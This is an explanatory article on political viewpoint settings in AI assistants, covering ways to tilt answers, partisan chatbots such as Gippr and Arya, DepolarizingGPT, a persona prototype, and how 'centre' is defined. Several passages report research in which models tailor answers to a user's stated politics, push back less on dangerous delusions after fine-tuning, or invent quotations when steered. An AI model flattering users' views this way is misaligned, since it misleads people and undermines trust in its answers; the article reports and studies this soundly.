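# Political perspective settings in AI assistants and the words used to label them

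## What a political perspective setting is

A political perspective setting lets users choose the political viewpoint from which an AI assistant answers. It may be a menu with entries such as "conservative", "libertarian" or "progressive", perhaps with a "balanced", "neutral" or "centre" entry for people who would rather not pick a side. Each entry is called a lens, and its on-screen name is its label. The default is how the assistant answers users who haven't chosen an entry.

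Assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Developers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. Some instructions come from the company behind the product. These are often called the system prompt, and users do not normally see them. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality*, a guide for developers, explains that they guide the tone, level of detail and style of an assistant's responses. Custom instructions serve a similar purpose, but the user writes them once and the assistant applies them in every chat. A preset is a ready-made option that users can choose instead of writing their own instructions.

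The company decides how the assistant behaves when none of these choices has been made. In *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025), OpenAI says that ChatGPT should be objective by default, especially where political or cultural viewpoints compete. In *The power of personalized AI* (2025), OpenAI tells users that one person's customised ChatGPT may respond very differently from another's, and that this is intentional. A perspective setting applies the same idea to politics.

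### Four ways to make an answer lean

A developer can put an instruction in the prompt, train the model further, choose the sources the assistant searches, or alter the numbers inside the model while it writes.

An instruction is the easiest of these to apply, and a single line has a measurable effect. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B the system prompt "Respond as an American conservative Republican", or its liberal Democrat counterpart, and measured how the model represented 9,493 common words internally. With no system prompt, a word's closeness to "liberal" had almost no relation to its closeness to "good" (a correlation of 0.02). Under the liberal prompt, the correlation rose to 0.75. Under the conservative prompt, the pattern reversed, and words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" (0.79). Seven other models changed in much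 the same way. These figures describe internal associations, not answers, but they suggest that a short instruction changes more than vocabulary.

Some instructions have a more superficial effect. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prompts such as one casting it as an economist who emphasises market efficiency. The model's tone changed a great deal, but its underlying ideology changed less coherently. The wording may account for part of the contrast, since the economist prompt described a profession and named no party.

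Further training, which developers call fine-tuning, changes the model itself. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) used it to make LeftWingGPT, RightWingGPT and DepolarizingGPT. The training text for the left-wing model came from publications such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*, and the text for the right-wing model came from publications such as *National Review* and *The American Conservative*. Rozado added book excerpts and answers that another model had generated. RightWingGPT's training text contained 31,848 snippets, and fine-tuning moved the model to the right on all four political tests that Rozado reports for it.

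A small amount of training text can shift a model's politics. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers, all in dry academic prose. The resulting models shifted in the matching direction on criminal justice, the environment and even holiday planning. The right-leaning version also gave extreme answers to 28% of open questions such as "What do you think about immigrants?", while the original model gave none. A company that wanted only a free-market perspective could therefore also change the model's answers on other topics. Training on encyclopedia text can also have an effect. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) compares how often versions of one small model, Qwen3-8B, ended up adopting the positions of users with different politics. The original and a version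 adapted on Wikipedia adopted left-wing users' positions more often. A version adapted on Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, adopted right-wing users' positions more often, especially those of the radical right.

Many assistants look up documents before they answer, so the choice of documents can tilt the reply without any change to the model. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, added accurate but one-sided documents to a collection covering 210 controversial questions. When these made up about 19% of the debate material on a topic, all four models they tested shifted towards the favoured side. Their remedy gives the model two supporting documents, two opposing and one neutral, along with an instruction against bias. It moved the average stance 0.11 to 0.35 closer to zero on a scale from −1 to +1. This mix of documents is one exact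 meaning of "balanced", among several. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models choosing one of three articles on an event were less likely to pick the right-leaning one even without seeing the sources, and that the gap widened when they could see which outlet each article came from.

The remaining method changes activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction in these numbers that separates Republican from Democratic text in Llama 3.1 8B. Tam then pushed the model along that direction as it completed the sentence "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would". When pushed left, the model wrote that about 41 million workers would earn more and credited the figure to the Economic Policy Institute. When Tam pushed it right,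 it wrote that the rise would cost the average family about $1,200 a year and credited the libertarian Cato Institute. On other prompts the method produced invented quotations from real politicians, which makes it a risky way to build a perspective setting. It also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only when a developer publishes the weights.

### One question under three options

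The question "Should the minimum wage be raised?" has a factual part and a part that facts cannot settle. The US federal minimum has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. According to the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office's *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, an increase would raise the earnings of most low-wage workers and lift some families out of poverty, but it would leave other low-wage workers jobless. The office adds that research on the employment effect varies widely: many studies find little or no effect, and many others find substantial job losses.

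In *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023), the Congressional Budget Office analysed a bill to raise the minimum wage to $17 by July 2029. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reported the main estimates: about 400,000 people lifted out of poverty and about 700,000 jobs lost on average, with a median of 500,000. Politicians of both parties then emphasised different numbers from the same analysis, as a lens does. *Raise the Wage Act Will Lift 400,000 People Out of Poverty* (2023), from the Democrats on the Committee on Education and the Workforce, led with the poverty figure and raises for up to 19 million workers. In the Senate HELP Committee's *CBO: Democrats' $17 Minimum Wage Bill to Cost 1.4 Million American Jobs*, Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican, led with a loss of up to 1.4 million jobs, twice the average estimate.

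The replies below are illustrations, with figures from the budget office's estimates.

| Option | Sketch of a reply | Factual claims | Value judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left lens | Yes. The federal minimum has not moved since 2009. A $17 minimum would lift about 400,000 people out of poverty. Nobody who works full time should be poor, and that is worth some risk to jobs. | The 2009 date; the poverty estimate | Full-time work should keep people out of poverty; the gains justify the risk |
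| Right lens | No. A $17 minimum would cost about 700,000 jobs, and low-wage workers would be the ones to lose them. Government should not forbid a job that worker and employer both accept. | The jobs estimate; who bears the loss | People should be free to agree on a wage; the state should not override them |
| "Balanced" | It depends on how you weigh higher pay against lost jobs. A $17 minimum would lift about 400,000 people out of poverty and cost about 700,000 jobs, though studies of the job losses disagree. | Both estimates; the disagreement among studies | Poverty and jobs are the effects to weigh, and they deserve equal space |

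An uncertain estimate is still a factual claim, because evidence could show it to be wrong, whereas no study could disprove the sentence about what government should forbid. The left and right replies also lean by leaving out each other's main number, though a reader who checked every figure would find no error. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that ChatGPT's customisation controls "don't change the facts". Both replies could meet that standard and still lead readers to opposite conclusions.

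The "balanced" reply gives no verdict, but someone still had to choose what to include. It leaves out prices, business owners and the federal deficit. It also considers only one target, $17 an hour, although IBTimes UK's *Warning Over $25 Minimum Wage Bill* describes a pending proposal for $25. A $17 minimum looks more moderate beside $25 than beside $7.25, and the same difficulty arises with the word "centre".

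### What a perspective setting is not

An assistant may adapt to a user's politics without being asked. This is inferred personalisation, and it differs from a perspective setting because the user did not choose it. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination that matched either Republican or Democratic voters. They entered these through custom instructions or through memory, which carries details between conversations, and never named a party. They then asked eight questions on other topics. Answers to the Republican persona mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while answers to the Democratic persona mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. Answers from an account with no stated views were closest to those for the Democratic persona with custom instructions. The study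 asked few questions and replies vary between runs, so it is better evidence that the adaptation happens than of how large it is.

Stating a political identity can have the same kind of effect, even when the asker doesn't request a matching viewpoint. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that models' answers to survey questions were usually closer to those of Democrats, but flipped when the asker began "As a conservative Republican". The answers barely changed when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, perhaps because they were already close to that position.

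A separate partisan product also differs from a setting, because the user picks a service and gets whatever leaning comes with it. Truth Social, President Trump's social network, launched an AI search tool in August 2025 using technology from the company Perplexity. For *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025), Axios put seven matched questions to that tool and to Perplexity's public site. Most answers were similar, but the two sets of sources did not overlap, and Fox News was the most common or only source in every Truth Social reply. Truth Social's announcement had not mentioned any restriction on sources. When a writer for the Columbia Journalism Review later asked the tool about the Iran war, all ten sources came from Fox News. The similar answers in the Axios test suggest that a slanted source list does not necessarily mean a slanted answer. However,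 most of Axios' questions had settled factual answers, while the shifts that Yang and colleagues found were on disputed questions.

Tone presets are the settings that look most like political perspective settings on screen. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users choose Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical, or stay with Default. A seventh preset, Nerdy, was available at launch but has since been removed. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* describes further controls for traits such as warmth and enthusiasm. According to OpenAI, a preset changes how ChatGPT communicates but not its abilities or safety rules, and saved memories or custom instructions can override it. So "Cynical" should make a reply about the minimum wage sarcastic without making it favor or oppose an increase. OpenAI describes Default as "clear and neutral". In a list of tones,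 "neutral" refers to manner, but a user could easily read it as a promise about politics.

Changing a model's tone can also change the substance of its answers. Graham and colleagues rewrote accurate food-safety answers in the voice of a wellness magazine and trained GPT-4.1 on 100 of them. The model then pushed back less when users described dangerous delusions. Its score fell from 0.74 to 0.58, where 1 means full pushback. This change came from training, whereas OpenAI's guide for developers likens ChatGPT's presets to written instructions, which may not have the same side effect.

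### Label, instruction and answer

A perspective setting consists of the label the user reads, the instruction behind it, and the answer the assistant gives. Instead of an instruction, the company may use a training set, a list of sources or a change to the model's activations. Any of these three layers can fail to match the others.

The label "conservative" can fit lenses with quite different instructions. The prompt that Kozlowski and colleagues used ties the word to one party in one country, but a conservative in Germany, or an American one at odds with the Republican Party, may mean something different by it. An instruction based on free markets would probably lead to a "no" on the minimum wage, while one based on the security of working families could lead to a "yes".

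An answer can also miss what its designers aimed for. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions they had used for their left- and right-leaning sets, and this moved it to the right of the original model. The original may have leaned left, so the new model is not necessarily right of any midpoint. Tam tried to remove partisanship by deleting the partisan direction from a model's activations, but the model still completed "Medicare for All would" with "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". Tam concludes that the deletion weakens partisan content but doesn't guarantee neutrality.

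Most users can inspect very little of this. Fidji Simo of OpenAI, in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, reports that many people prefer simple, guided control to a long list of settings, and a simple control shows only a word or two. Users also usually see only one version of an answer. Someone who reads the right-lens reply in the table gets an accurate jobs figure and no sign that the left-lens reply gave a poverty figure instead. Unless that reader asks again under another lens, the label is the only clue to the slant.

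## Products and proposals that let users choose a political viewpoint

OpenAI proposed something close to a perspective setting less than three months after launching ChatGPT. Users had been sharing answers they considered politically biased or offensive, and the company agreed that many of the complaints were valid. In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), OpenAI promised to improve the default, to let users define their AI's values "within broad bounds", and to seek public input on both the default and the bounds.

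The promise about values comes closest to a political setting. OpenAI wrote that each user should be able to customise the assistant within limits defined by society, and that it was already developing an upgrade to make this easy. It accepted that this would produce answers that other people, including OpenAI, might strongly disagree with. One reason it gave was that its charter commits it to avoid "undue concentration of power". It argued that it would break this commitment if it alone settled every question about the assistant's behaviour or if it built a single assistant for everyone.

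OpenAI also warned that taking customisation to the extreme could enable malicious uses and create "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". It concluded that some limits would always be necessary and that the challenge was to define them. It did not list the options users would have, or say whether they could ask for a socialist or nationalist assistant, for example.

The default was supposed to take no side. OpenAI's guidelines told the human reviewers who rate possible answers during training not to favour any political group. The company would treat any bias that emerged anyway as a bug.

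Shortly after Elon Musk confirmed plans for an "anti-woke" rival to ChatGPT, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told The Information that the company had been too slow to let users customise the chatbot. "We made a mistake," he said. He added that OpenAI did not want an AI biased in any particular direction, and that there were some lines AIs should never cross.

### What OpenAI has built since 2023

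The controls that followed mostly concern the assistant's manner. In January 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users fields for their name, their occupation, the traits they wanted and any rules the assistant should follow. The traits it advertised included "witty", "poetic" and "opinionated", but none named an ideology. A user could type "answer as a libertarian would" into the traits field and probably get something like a lens, but would have to think of the idea, write the instruction and judge the result, because OpenAI supplies neither a label for the viewpoint nor the instruction behind it.

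The tone presets of November 2025 did not include a political option either. When Simo introduced them, she repeated the 2023 warning with a personal example. She wrote that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might think about making him always agree with her, but that this would clearly be a bad idea. She thought personalisation that only reinforced a user's worldview would be unhelpful in the same way. OpenAI later added a slider for emoji use, with the positions "More", "Less" and "Default", according to TestDevLab's *OpenAI Adds Custom Sliders to Tune ChatGPT's Personality*. ChatGPT users still have to write any political instruction themselves.

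Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2025 that he wanted ChatGPT to have a default "center of the road, middle stance" that users could push towards their own preferences, according to a summary of The Verge's report in BrainAI Pro's *Sam Altman on the GPT‑5 rollout, data centers, Chrome and brain interfaces*. He also wanted ChatGPT to be personal without pushing a particular ideology. He and other executives were speaking on the record to ten reporters at a dinner in San Francisco, a week after the troubled launch of GPT-5. The Verge was also at the dinner, which Casey Newton describes in Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*.

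Altman's version has the basic structure of a perspective setting, a default that users can move away from, but it has no menu, and he gave no limit on how far a user could push. His description of the default also differed from OpenAI's earlier ones. In January 2025 OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be "as politically unbiased as possible" by default, in July it wanted the default to be objective, and in August Altman put it in the middle. These aims can conflict. If one party has a figure wrong, an objective answer gives the right figure, which may be far from the midpoint between the parties.

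By 2026 Altman doubted that people wanted such controls. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman watched 900 million people talk to one personality every week* recounts an interview in which he said that almost no one wants to set sliders for how ChatGPT should behave, just as people don't do this for their friends. He had instead asked a few people he considers wise, including clinical psychologists and people from spiritual traditions, to write different instruction manuals for ChatGPT. The newsletter's writer concluded that successful products will work out what users want without asking. Applied to politics, that would mean personalising answers to the views an assistant infers a user holds.

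ChatGPT already does a little of this through its memory of past conversations. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026), Princeton University researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five US states in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections. Each participant asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges from different companies then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without information on which answers drew on memory.

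With memory on, answers shifted slightly towards the participant's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. On the seven-point scale, an answer with memory and one without differed by only about 0.1 points more than two answers without memory did. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. The 576 answers to questions that asked for voting advice contained only 2 outright recommendations. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that the memory switch acts as a weak political control, although its label doesn't mention politics.

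### Assistants with one political identity

Other companies sell a whole assistant under one political identity, so users choose a viewpoint by choosing a product. In PJ Media's *The Rise of Woke AI* (2026), a columnist urges conservatives to do this, picking a like-minded chatbot as they might pick like-minded friends. The columnist expects every assistant to reflect the leanings of its owners and developers, and so wants users to consider politics alongside speed and power. One of the column's test questions is whether Canada was wrong to "de-bank" truckers who had protested against covid shutdowns. The columnist is not surprised that Musk's chatbot, Grok, would fault Canada, given Musk's views on free speech.

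Gippr, an early example of such a product, is named after President Ronald Reagan's nickname, "the Gipper". It comes from TUSK, a company that markets its web browser as free from censorship. TUSK's founder, Jeff Bermant, had asked ChatGPT whether schools should teach young children about gender identity and disliked the answers. Fox Business reported in *New conservative AI chatbot drops, named after President Reagan* that his team then spent a few months teaching conservative principles to its own version, which ran on OpenAI's technology.

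Gippr stated its political viewpoint in its replies. When Fox Business asked about Joe Biden and Donald Trump, it used the phrase "as a right conservative AI" in both answers, criticising Biden and supporting Trump's policies. Asked about teaching gender identity in schools, it first said that an AI has no place commenting on sexual identity, then said "as a conservative AI" that parents should handle such discussions. This reply was inconsistent because it presented Gippr both as a machine without opinions and as a spokesman for one side.

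TUSK's own descriptions of Gippr vary just as much. Bermant called it truthful and said its perspective was centre-right, not far-right. He acknowledged that conservatives disagree among themselves and said his team was open to building a chatbot with no bias. *Gippr AI Chatbot*, a TUSK press release for a later version, promises "traditional American answers". In another release, *Conservative-Friendly Google Gemini, Grok Chatbot Alternative AI Tool Launched* (2025), the company offers content with "a conservative slant". A third is titled *Get Unbiased Conservative Viewpoints From This Gemini Alternative AI Chatbot*.

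It is hard to see how one product can be both slanted and unbiased in the ordinary sense of the words. "Unbiased conservative viewpoints" might mean that no liberal company has watered down the conservative views, or that conservative views are the unbiased ones. A buyer could accept the first claim without accepting the second. "Traditional American" is a larger claim than "conservative", because it presents one political camp's views as the country's. TUSK's description of Gippr's sources is more informative than any of these phrases. TUSK says it used speeches by conservative thought leaders, policy papers from right-leaning think tanks and material from conservative media, but this does not specify which conservatives it chose.

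TUSK's search engine, unlike its chatbot, lets users choose "Left", "Center" or "Right" from a menu before searching, and changes the results according to the political alignment of each listing. A separate news feed lets them pick their preferred media sources. These controls are an older and simpler kind of personalisation because they select among pages that other people have written. Readers can see who published each result and judge it accordingly, whereas an assistant writes a new answer, which leaves them with less information for judging it. Someone still has to decide which pages count as "Center", and TUSK did not identify the rater or the scale in its announcement.

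Gab, a right-wing social network, markets its chatbot Arya with a comparable identity. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* quotes the company as saying it built Arya "with Christian values and conservative principles". The Gab AI service also has a menu of chatbot characters and lets users create their own. In 2024 its main screen invited visitors to "Ask Arya anything", according to Dataconomy's *What is Gab AI and how to chat without filters* (2024). Arya was the default, so visitors who did not choose a character started with the company's own rather than one that claimed to be neutral.

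Gab justifies this as a correction to the rest of the market. In its introduction to *Building Based AI and Redefining the AI Landscape*, an episode of its Parallel Polis Podcast, the company writes that Christians should counterbalance a "largely liberal-driven AI narrative". It says it wants a fair representation of values and perspectives, not to make AI religious. On this view, balance depends on the whole range of assistants on offer, so a single assistant can lean heavily as long as others lean the other way. The argument works only for people who use more than one assistant.

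Blue Square Alliance Against Hate, which campaigns against antisemitism, accuses Gab in *Gab AI* of designing Arya to amplify antisemitic and conspiratorial narratives. The group says Arya has generated tens of thousands of replies to people who tagged it on X. If that account is right, the label "conservative principles" poorly describes Arya's answers, and many conservatives would object to having those answers described as their views. The label may also mislead in the opposite direction, since The Decoder reports that a Washington Post test found more left-leaning than right-leaning answers from Arya.

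Grok, from Musk's company xAI, has no party or ideology in its main label. Musk has promoted it as "truth-seeking" and as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. Nearly every developer would claim to seek truth, so users can't tell from that label alone whether Grok leans left or right. "Anti-woke" identifies an opponent and probably leads many users to expect a conservative assistant. A person who hears only "truth-seeking" might take Grok's answers for a neutral default, while somebody who has followed Musk's politics would read the same answers as partisan. Gippr and Arya are easier to judge because users can at least compare their answers with what conservatives tend to believe.

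### DepolarizingGPT and its third answer

Rozado's models, described in the previous section, became part of DepolarizingGPT, which he built with Steve McIntosh, the cofounder and lead philosopher of the Institute for Cultural Evolution. McIntosh had read about Rozado's right-leaning chatbot and suggested that they make something to reduce polarisation. DepolarizingGPT answers every question with a left-wing answer, a right-wing answer and a "depolarizing" or "integrating" answer, all on one screen. Users don't choose a viewpoint, so the product needs no default, and anyone who reads one side's answer can see that the other side's exists.

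In *How artificial intelligence can be used to reduce polarization*, Rozado and McIntosh disclose the sources behind each model's answers. They trained the left-wing model on magazines and the work of writers such as the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, and the right-wing model on the work of writers such as the philosopher Roger Scruton and the economist Thomas Sowell. They trained the integrating model on the political philosophy of McIntosh's own institute.

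That philosophy divides Americans into three worldviews, called progressive, modernist and traditional, and aims for "win-win-win" policies that integrate the values of all three. Rozado and McIntosh say that the integrating answers are meant to "transcend centrism" rather than settle on a midpoint between left and right. At their best, the answers are supposed to reach a "higher ground" beyond the usual political spectrum, although the makers admit that some fall short.

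The integrating answer is therefore a separate political position, with its own theory of what divides Americans and how they can overcome it. On the minimum wage, for example, the integrating answer might be some other help for low earners that neither side had asked for. Many people would reject the theory behind it. A socialist may think that employers and workers have opposed interests which no policy can reconcile, and a religious traditionalist may not want moral convictions merged with progressive ones. For these readers, the integrating answer is one more opinion to weigh against the other two. Yet its label suggests peacemaking, while the other two answers are labelled with the names of the opposing sides.

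The answers also differ in ways that have little to do with politics. The left and right answers draw on many publications and authors, who often disagree with each other, while the integrating answer draws on a single institute. In *Announcing an Update to DepolarizingGPT*, McIntosh writes that the integrating answer now uses GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest model at the time, but he mentions no such upgrade for the other two. If they still run on older technology, a reader may prefer the integrating answer because a better model wrote it. McIntosh also calls the left and right answers "responsible", which means that the makers chose which versions of each side to include.

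### Andrew Hall's menu of personas

Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford University, has built a small web app that comes closer to a full perspective setting. He describes it in the Free Systems essay *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, where he argues that explicit choice is better than quiet personalisation. He wrote the essay just after the Trump administration published guidance on "ideologically neutral" AI. He discloses consulting income from Meta and from a16z crypto, an investment firm.

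A user of the app types a political question and first gets an answer that Hall calls "neutral" (the quotation marks are his). The app produces this answer by sending the question to Google's Gemini with a set of instructions, which combines the guidance on political topics from the system prompts of Claude, OpenAI and Grok. Hall has some evidence that people want such a default. In research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, he found that Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans the reverse, but that both liked neutral answers best.

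After the neutral answer, the user can pick an ideological persona from a menu of five, including "Libertarian" and "MAGA", the name of Trump's political movement. The personas differ only in their prompts, which Hall developed with help from Claude. Each prompt combines simple instructions about the persona with recommended reading. Hall calls the app a rough prototype. It shows that the engineering is easy and that the difficult decisions are what to put on the menu and when to show it to people.

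For a real chatbot Hall sketches three possible designs:

- **In-conversation invitations.** The assistant answers a political question and then offers a deeper analysis from a persona with a stated point of view. Hall thinks this is probably the simplest design and the one that interrupts people least, but if few users accept the invitation, it won't solve the problem.
- **Multi-perspective outputs.** The assistant shows answers from different viewpoints side by side, much as DepolarizingGPT does. Users see the disagreement whether or not they ask for it. They may find the extra text frustrating, and somebody has to decide which viewpoints to pair.
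- **Persona marketplace.** Users choose a point of view before they ask anything political. This makes the choice most explicit, but most conversations with an assistant have nothing to do with politics. People might also forget what they had chosen, or settle into an echo chamber.

The pairing problem appears in Hall's example. For a question about restricting gender-affirming care for minors, he imagines an assistant that offers "an LGBTQ+ Rights lens" and "a conservative social values lens". The first label refers to a cause and the second to a broad political tradition. A different pair, such as "parental rights" and "medical autonomy", would frame the dispute differently before the user read either answer. A fixed menu like the app's avoids this problem, but every question must then fit the same five personas.

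Hall also considers who should write the personas, because he expects companies to be uncomfortable doing it themselves. A persona that is slightly wrong can become a caricature, which may offend the people it represents or mislead everyone else. Companies could work with political groups to get their approval for each persona, and tell users about the partnership. They could open a marketplace where any group can publish a persona, though they would then have to curate or rank the entries. Or they could write personas in-house and base each one on the published texts and speeches of a well-known political figure, so that users know which ideas it draws on.

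All three approaches require someone to make a political decision. In a partnership, the company must decide which organisation speaks for conservatives or socialists, and movements often split over that question. In a marketplace, the ranking would matter a great deal if most people chose from the first few entries. Public figures change their minds, and few represent a whole tradition. Still, any of the three would tell users more than a label alone, because they could look up the group, the author or the speeches.

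One reader of the essay could not tell how Hall had arrived at the five perspectives and asked whether Claude had proposed them. The reader suggested adding "Old School Republican", "Social Democrat" and "Green", along with a "Show More" button, and also wanted people to be able to describe themselves in their own words, for example as socially progressive but economically conservative.

The complaint is serious because a menu limits the views that a user can ask for and makes some views seem more normal than others. An old-school Republican who favours free trade may find "MAGA" further from their own views than the neutral answer. A longer list would help some people, but it would be slower to use and never complete. Letting users write their own description allows for any view, but it turns the setting back into something like ChatGPT's custom instructions, with the work left to the user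 and no one vouching for the result.

A second reader proposed that an outside body, ideally one run by ethicists, write the personas as add-on "skills" that the big assistants would use by default for political questions. The reader noted that AI companies could then claim to have acted responsibly while the outside body answered for the ideology and its performance. That might well appeal to companies, but it would give one institution a great deal of influence over how several assistants present politics.

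### The market in late 2026

No major assistant appears to have launched a built-in menu of political viewpoints by early December 2026. The evidence is thin, mainly the absence of any announcement, and companies can add or test settings without publicity. Working examples come from small companies and individual researchers. People who use the large assistants can write their own instructions, leave memory on and get answers tilted slightly towards their own side, or switch to a product with a different reputation.

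| Product or proposal | Names of the options | Default | Who writes the lenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No political options; tone presets and free-text instructions | "Objective", or a "middle stance" in Altman's words | The user |
| Gippr | None; sold as conservative | "Right conservative" | TUSK |
| TUSK search filter | Left, Center, Right | Not stated in TUSK's announcement | Not stated; the filter sorts existing pages |
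| Gab AI | A menu of characters, plus custom ones | Arya, with "Christian values and conservative principles" | Gab; users for custom characters |
| Grok | None; sold as "truth-seeking" | The same | xAI |
| DepolarizingGPT | Left-wing, right-wing, depolarizing or "integrating" | All three at once | Rozado and McIntosh |
| Hall's prototype | Five personas, including Libertarian and MAGA | "Neutral" | Hall, with help from Claude |

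## What "centre" means and why it depends on a map

TUSK's search filter has an option marked "Center", and Altman wants ChatGPT to take a "middle stance" by default. A view can only be in the middle of some arrangement of political views, just as a town can only be in the middle of a particular region. TUSK's announcement and Altman's remarks both left the arrangement unstated. The omission matters if choosing an arrangement is itself a political act, and the argument that it is has four steps:

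1. A centre needs an axis (a line along which views can lie), a population (the people, parties or policies on that line) and a zero point (the spot that counts as the middle).
2. People can choose each of these in several defensible ways.
3. Different choices put different views at the centre.
4. Calling a view "centre" therefore involves a political judgement, even if the person who wrote the label never noticed making one.

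Few people would dispute that a centre needs these three things. The argument depends on whether the choices are really open and whether they change the label much.

### Five definitions of the centre

The simplest meaning of "centre" is the midpoint of a scale, which is 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. This midpoint depends only on the options the scale's author wrote down. If the author adds two more extreme options at the right-hand end, the scale runs from 1 to 9 and the midpoint moves to 5, although nobody has changed their mind.

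The median voter is the person in the middle when everyone lines up from left to right. Anthony Downs made the idea famous in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Suppose two parties compete and everybody votes for the nearer one. A party standing exactly where the median voter does will beat a rival to its left, because it wins the median voter and everyone to the right, which is more than half. It will beat a rival to its right for the same reason. Both parties therefore have a reason to move towards the median. The result assumes a single line, two parties and full turnout, and real parties often stay well apart.

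A centre can also be the midpoint between the main parties. If two parties stand at 3 and 5 on a left-right scale, the centre is 4. If the right-wing party then moves to 7, the centre moves to 5, so a party can move this kind of centre towards itself by becoming more extreme. In a country with six parties, someone must also decide which ones count as main parties.

Some people treat the status quo as the centre, because keeping a policy looks more moderate than changing it. This definition is easy to check, but it favours the side whose policy is already law. On the minimum wage, it would mean leaving the rate at $7.25. *Moderates* (Fowler, Hill and colleagues, 2023) analysed surveys from 2016 to 2018 and found that about 80% of the people it classed as moderates wanted an increase. An assistant that took its centre from those people, rather than from current law, would support an increase.

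Finally, the centre can be whatever most experts accept. This works best for factual questions, and even then the consensus may be close to one side. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that human activity is warming the planet, which in American politics puts them nearer to the Democrats. Expert consensus offers less guidance on the minimum wage, where studies have reached different results and the question is partly about values.

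These definitions sometimes coincide, which makes their differences easy to overlook. In *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, Broockman (2015) wrote seven-point scales for twelve issues, with the typical Democratic position at 3 and the typical Republican one at 5. Broockman built the scales so that the "moderate" policy at 4 could represent three different centres, since it was the midpoint of the scale, lay between the parties and usually described the status quo.

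### One health-care answer in two countries

The following numbers are invented. Asked about health care, an assistant answers that the government should require everyone to have insurance and should help people who can't afford it. On a scale where 1 means that the government runs all health care and 7 means that it pays for none, this answer is at 4. In each of two countries, 100 voters place themselves on the same scale:

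| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 14 | 22 | 25 | 18 | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| Country B | 3 | 7 | 11 | 18 | 25 | 22 | 14 |

In Country A, 36 voters are at 1 or 2 and another 25 are at 3, so the median is 3. In Country B, 39 voters are at 4 or below and another 25 are at 5, so the median is 5.

A labelling rule is also necessary. Suppose that an answer less than one point from the centre counts as "centre", that one at least one point but less than two points away counts as "centre-left" or "centre-right", and that anything further out is "left" or "right". By the midpoint of the scale, the health-care answer is centre in both countries. Measured from the median voter, it is centre-right in Country A and centre-left in Country B. The other definitions spread the labels further:

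| Definition of the centre | Zero point in A | Label in A | Zero point in B | Label in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the scale | 4 | Centre | 4 | Centre |
| Median voter | 3 | Centre-right | 5 | Centre-left |
| Midpoint between main parties | 4 (parties at 2 and 6) | Centre | 5.5 (parties at 4 and 7) | Centre-left |
| Status quo | 2 | Right | 6 | Left |
| Expert consensus | 3 | Centre-right | 3 | Centre-right |

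The same sentence gets every label from left to right, and no one has misread it or made an arithmetical mistake.

A company that sells one assistant in both countries might pool their voters to avoid the problem. The median of all 200 is 4, which would make the answer "centre" for everyone, but it would still be to the right of the typical voter in Country A and to the left of the typical voter in Country B. If the company used a separate median for each country, the "centre" lens would have to give different advice in each.

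The width of the middle band also matters. If "centre" included answers exactly one point from the median, the health-care answer would count as centre in both countries. A company could make its assistant look more centrist by widening the band, without changing any of its answers.

### People whose views average to zero

The health-care example has only one issue. With several, someone has to combine them, and the result can describe a person very badly.

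Suppose that −5 is far left and +5 is far right. Ana is at −3 on economics and +3 on social questions. She wants higher taxes, stronger unions and tighter limits on abortion. Ben is at +3 on economics and −3 on social questions, so he disagrees with her about almost everything. Carla is at 0 on both. A single left-right score that averages the two positions puts all three at zero, although only Carla prefers middling policies.

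The score also depends on how much each topic counts. If economics counts twice as much as social questions, Ana's score is (−3 − 3 + 3) ÷ 3 = −1 and Ben's is +1. Ana is now centre-left and Ben centre-right, while Carla stays at zero. If Ana chose a "centre" lens because an online quiz had labelled her a centrist, the assistant would probably give her Carla's answers.

Political scientists disagree about how many real voters are like Carla. In two national surveys, Broockman asked people to choose among seven concrete policies on each of the twelve issues, including policies more extreme than almost anyone in Congress supported. On a typical issue, about 30% chose one of the two most left-wing policies. But hardly anyone chose such policies on every issue, so most people's average was close to 4. People with moderate average scores were no more likely than others to support moderate policies.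 Broockman concludes that a middling score usually measures how mixed a person's views are and reveals little about how moderate they are on any one issue.

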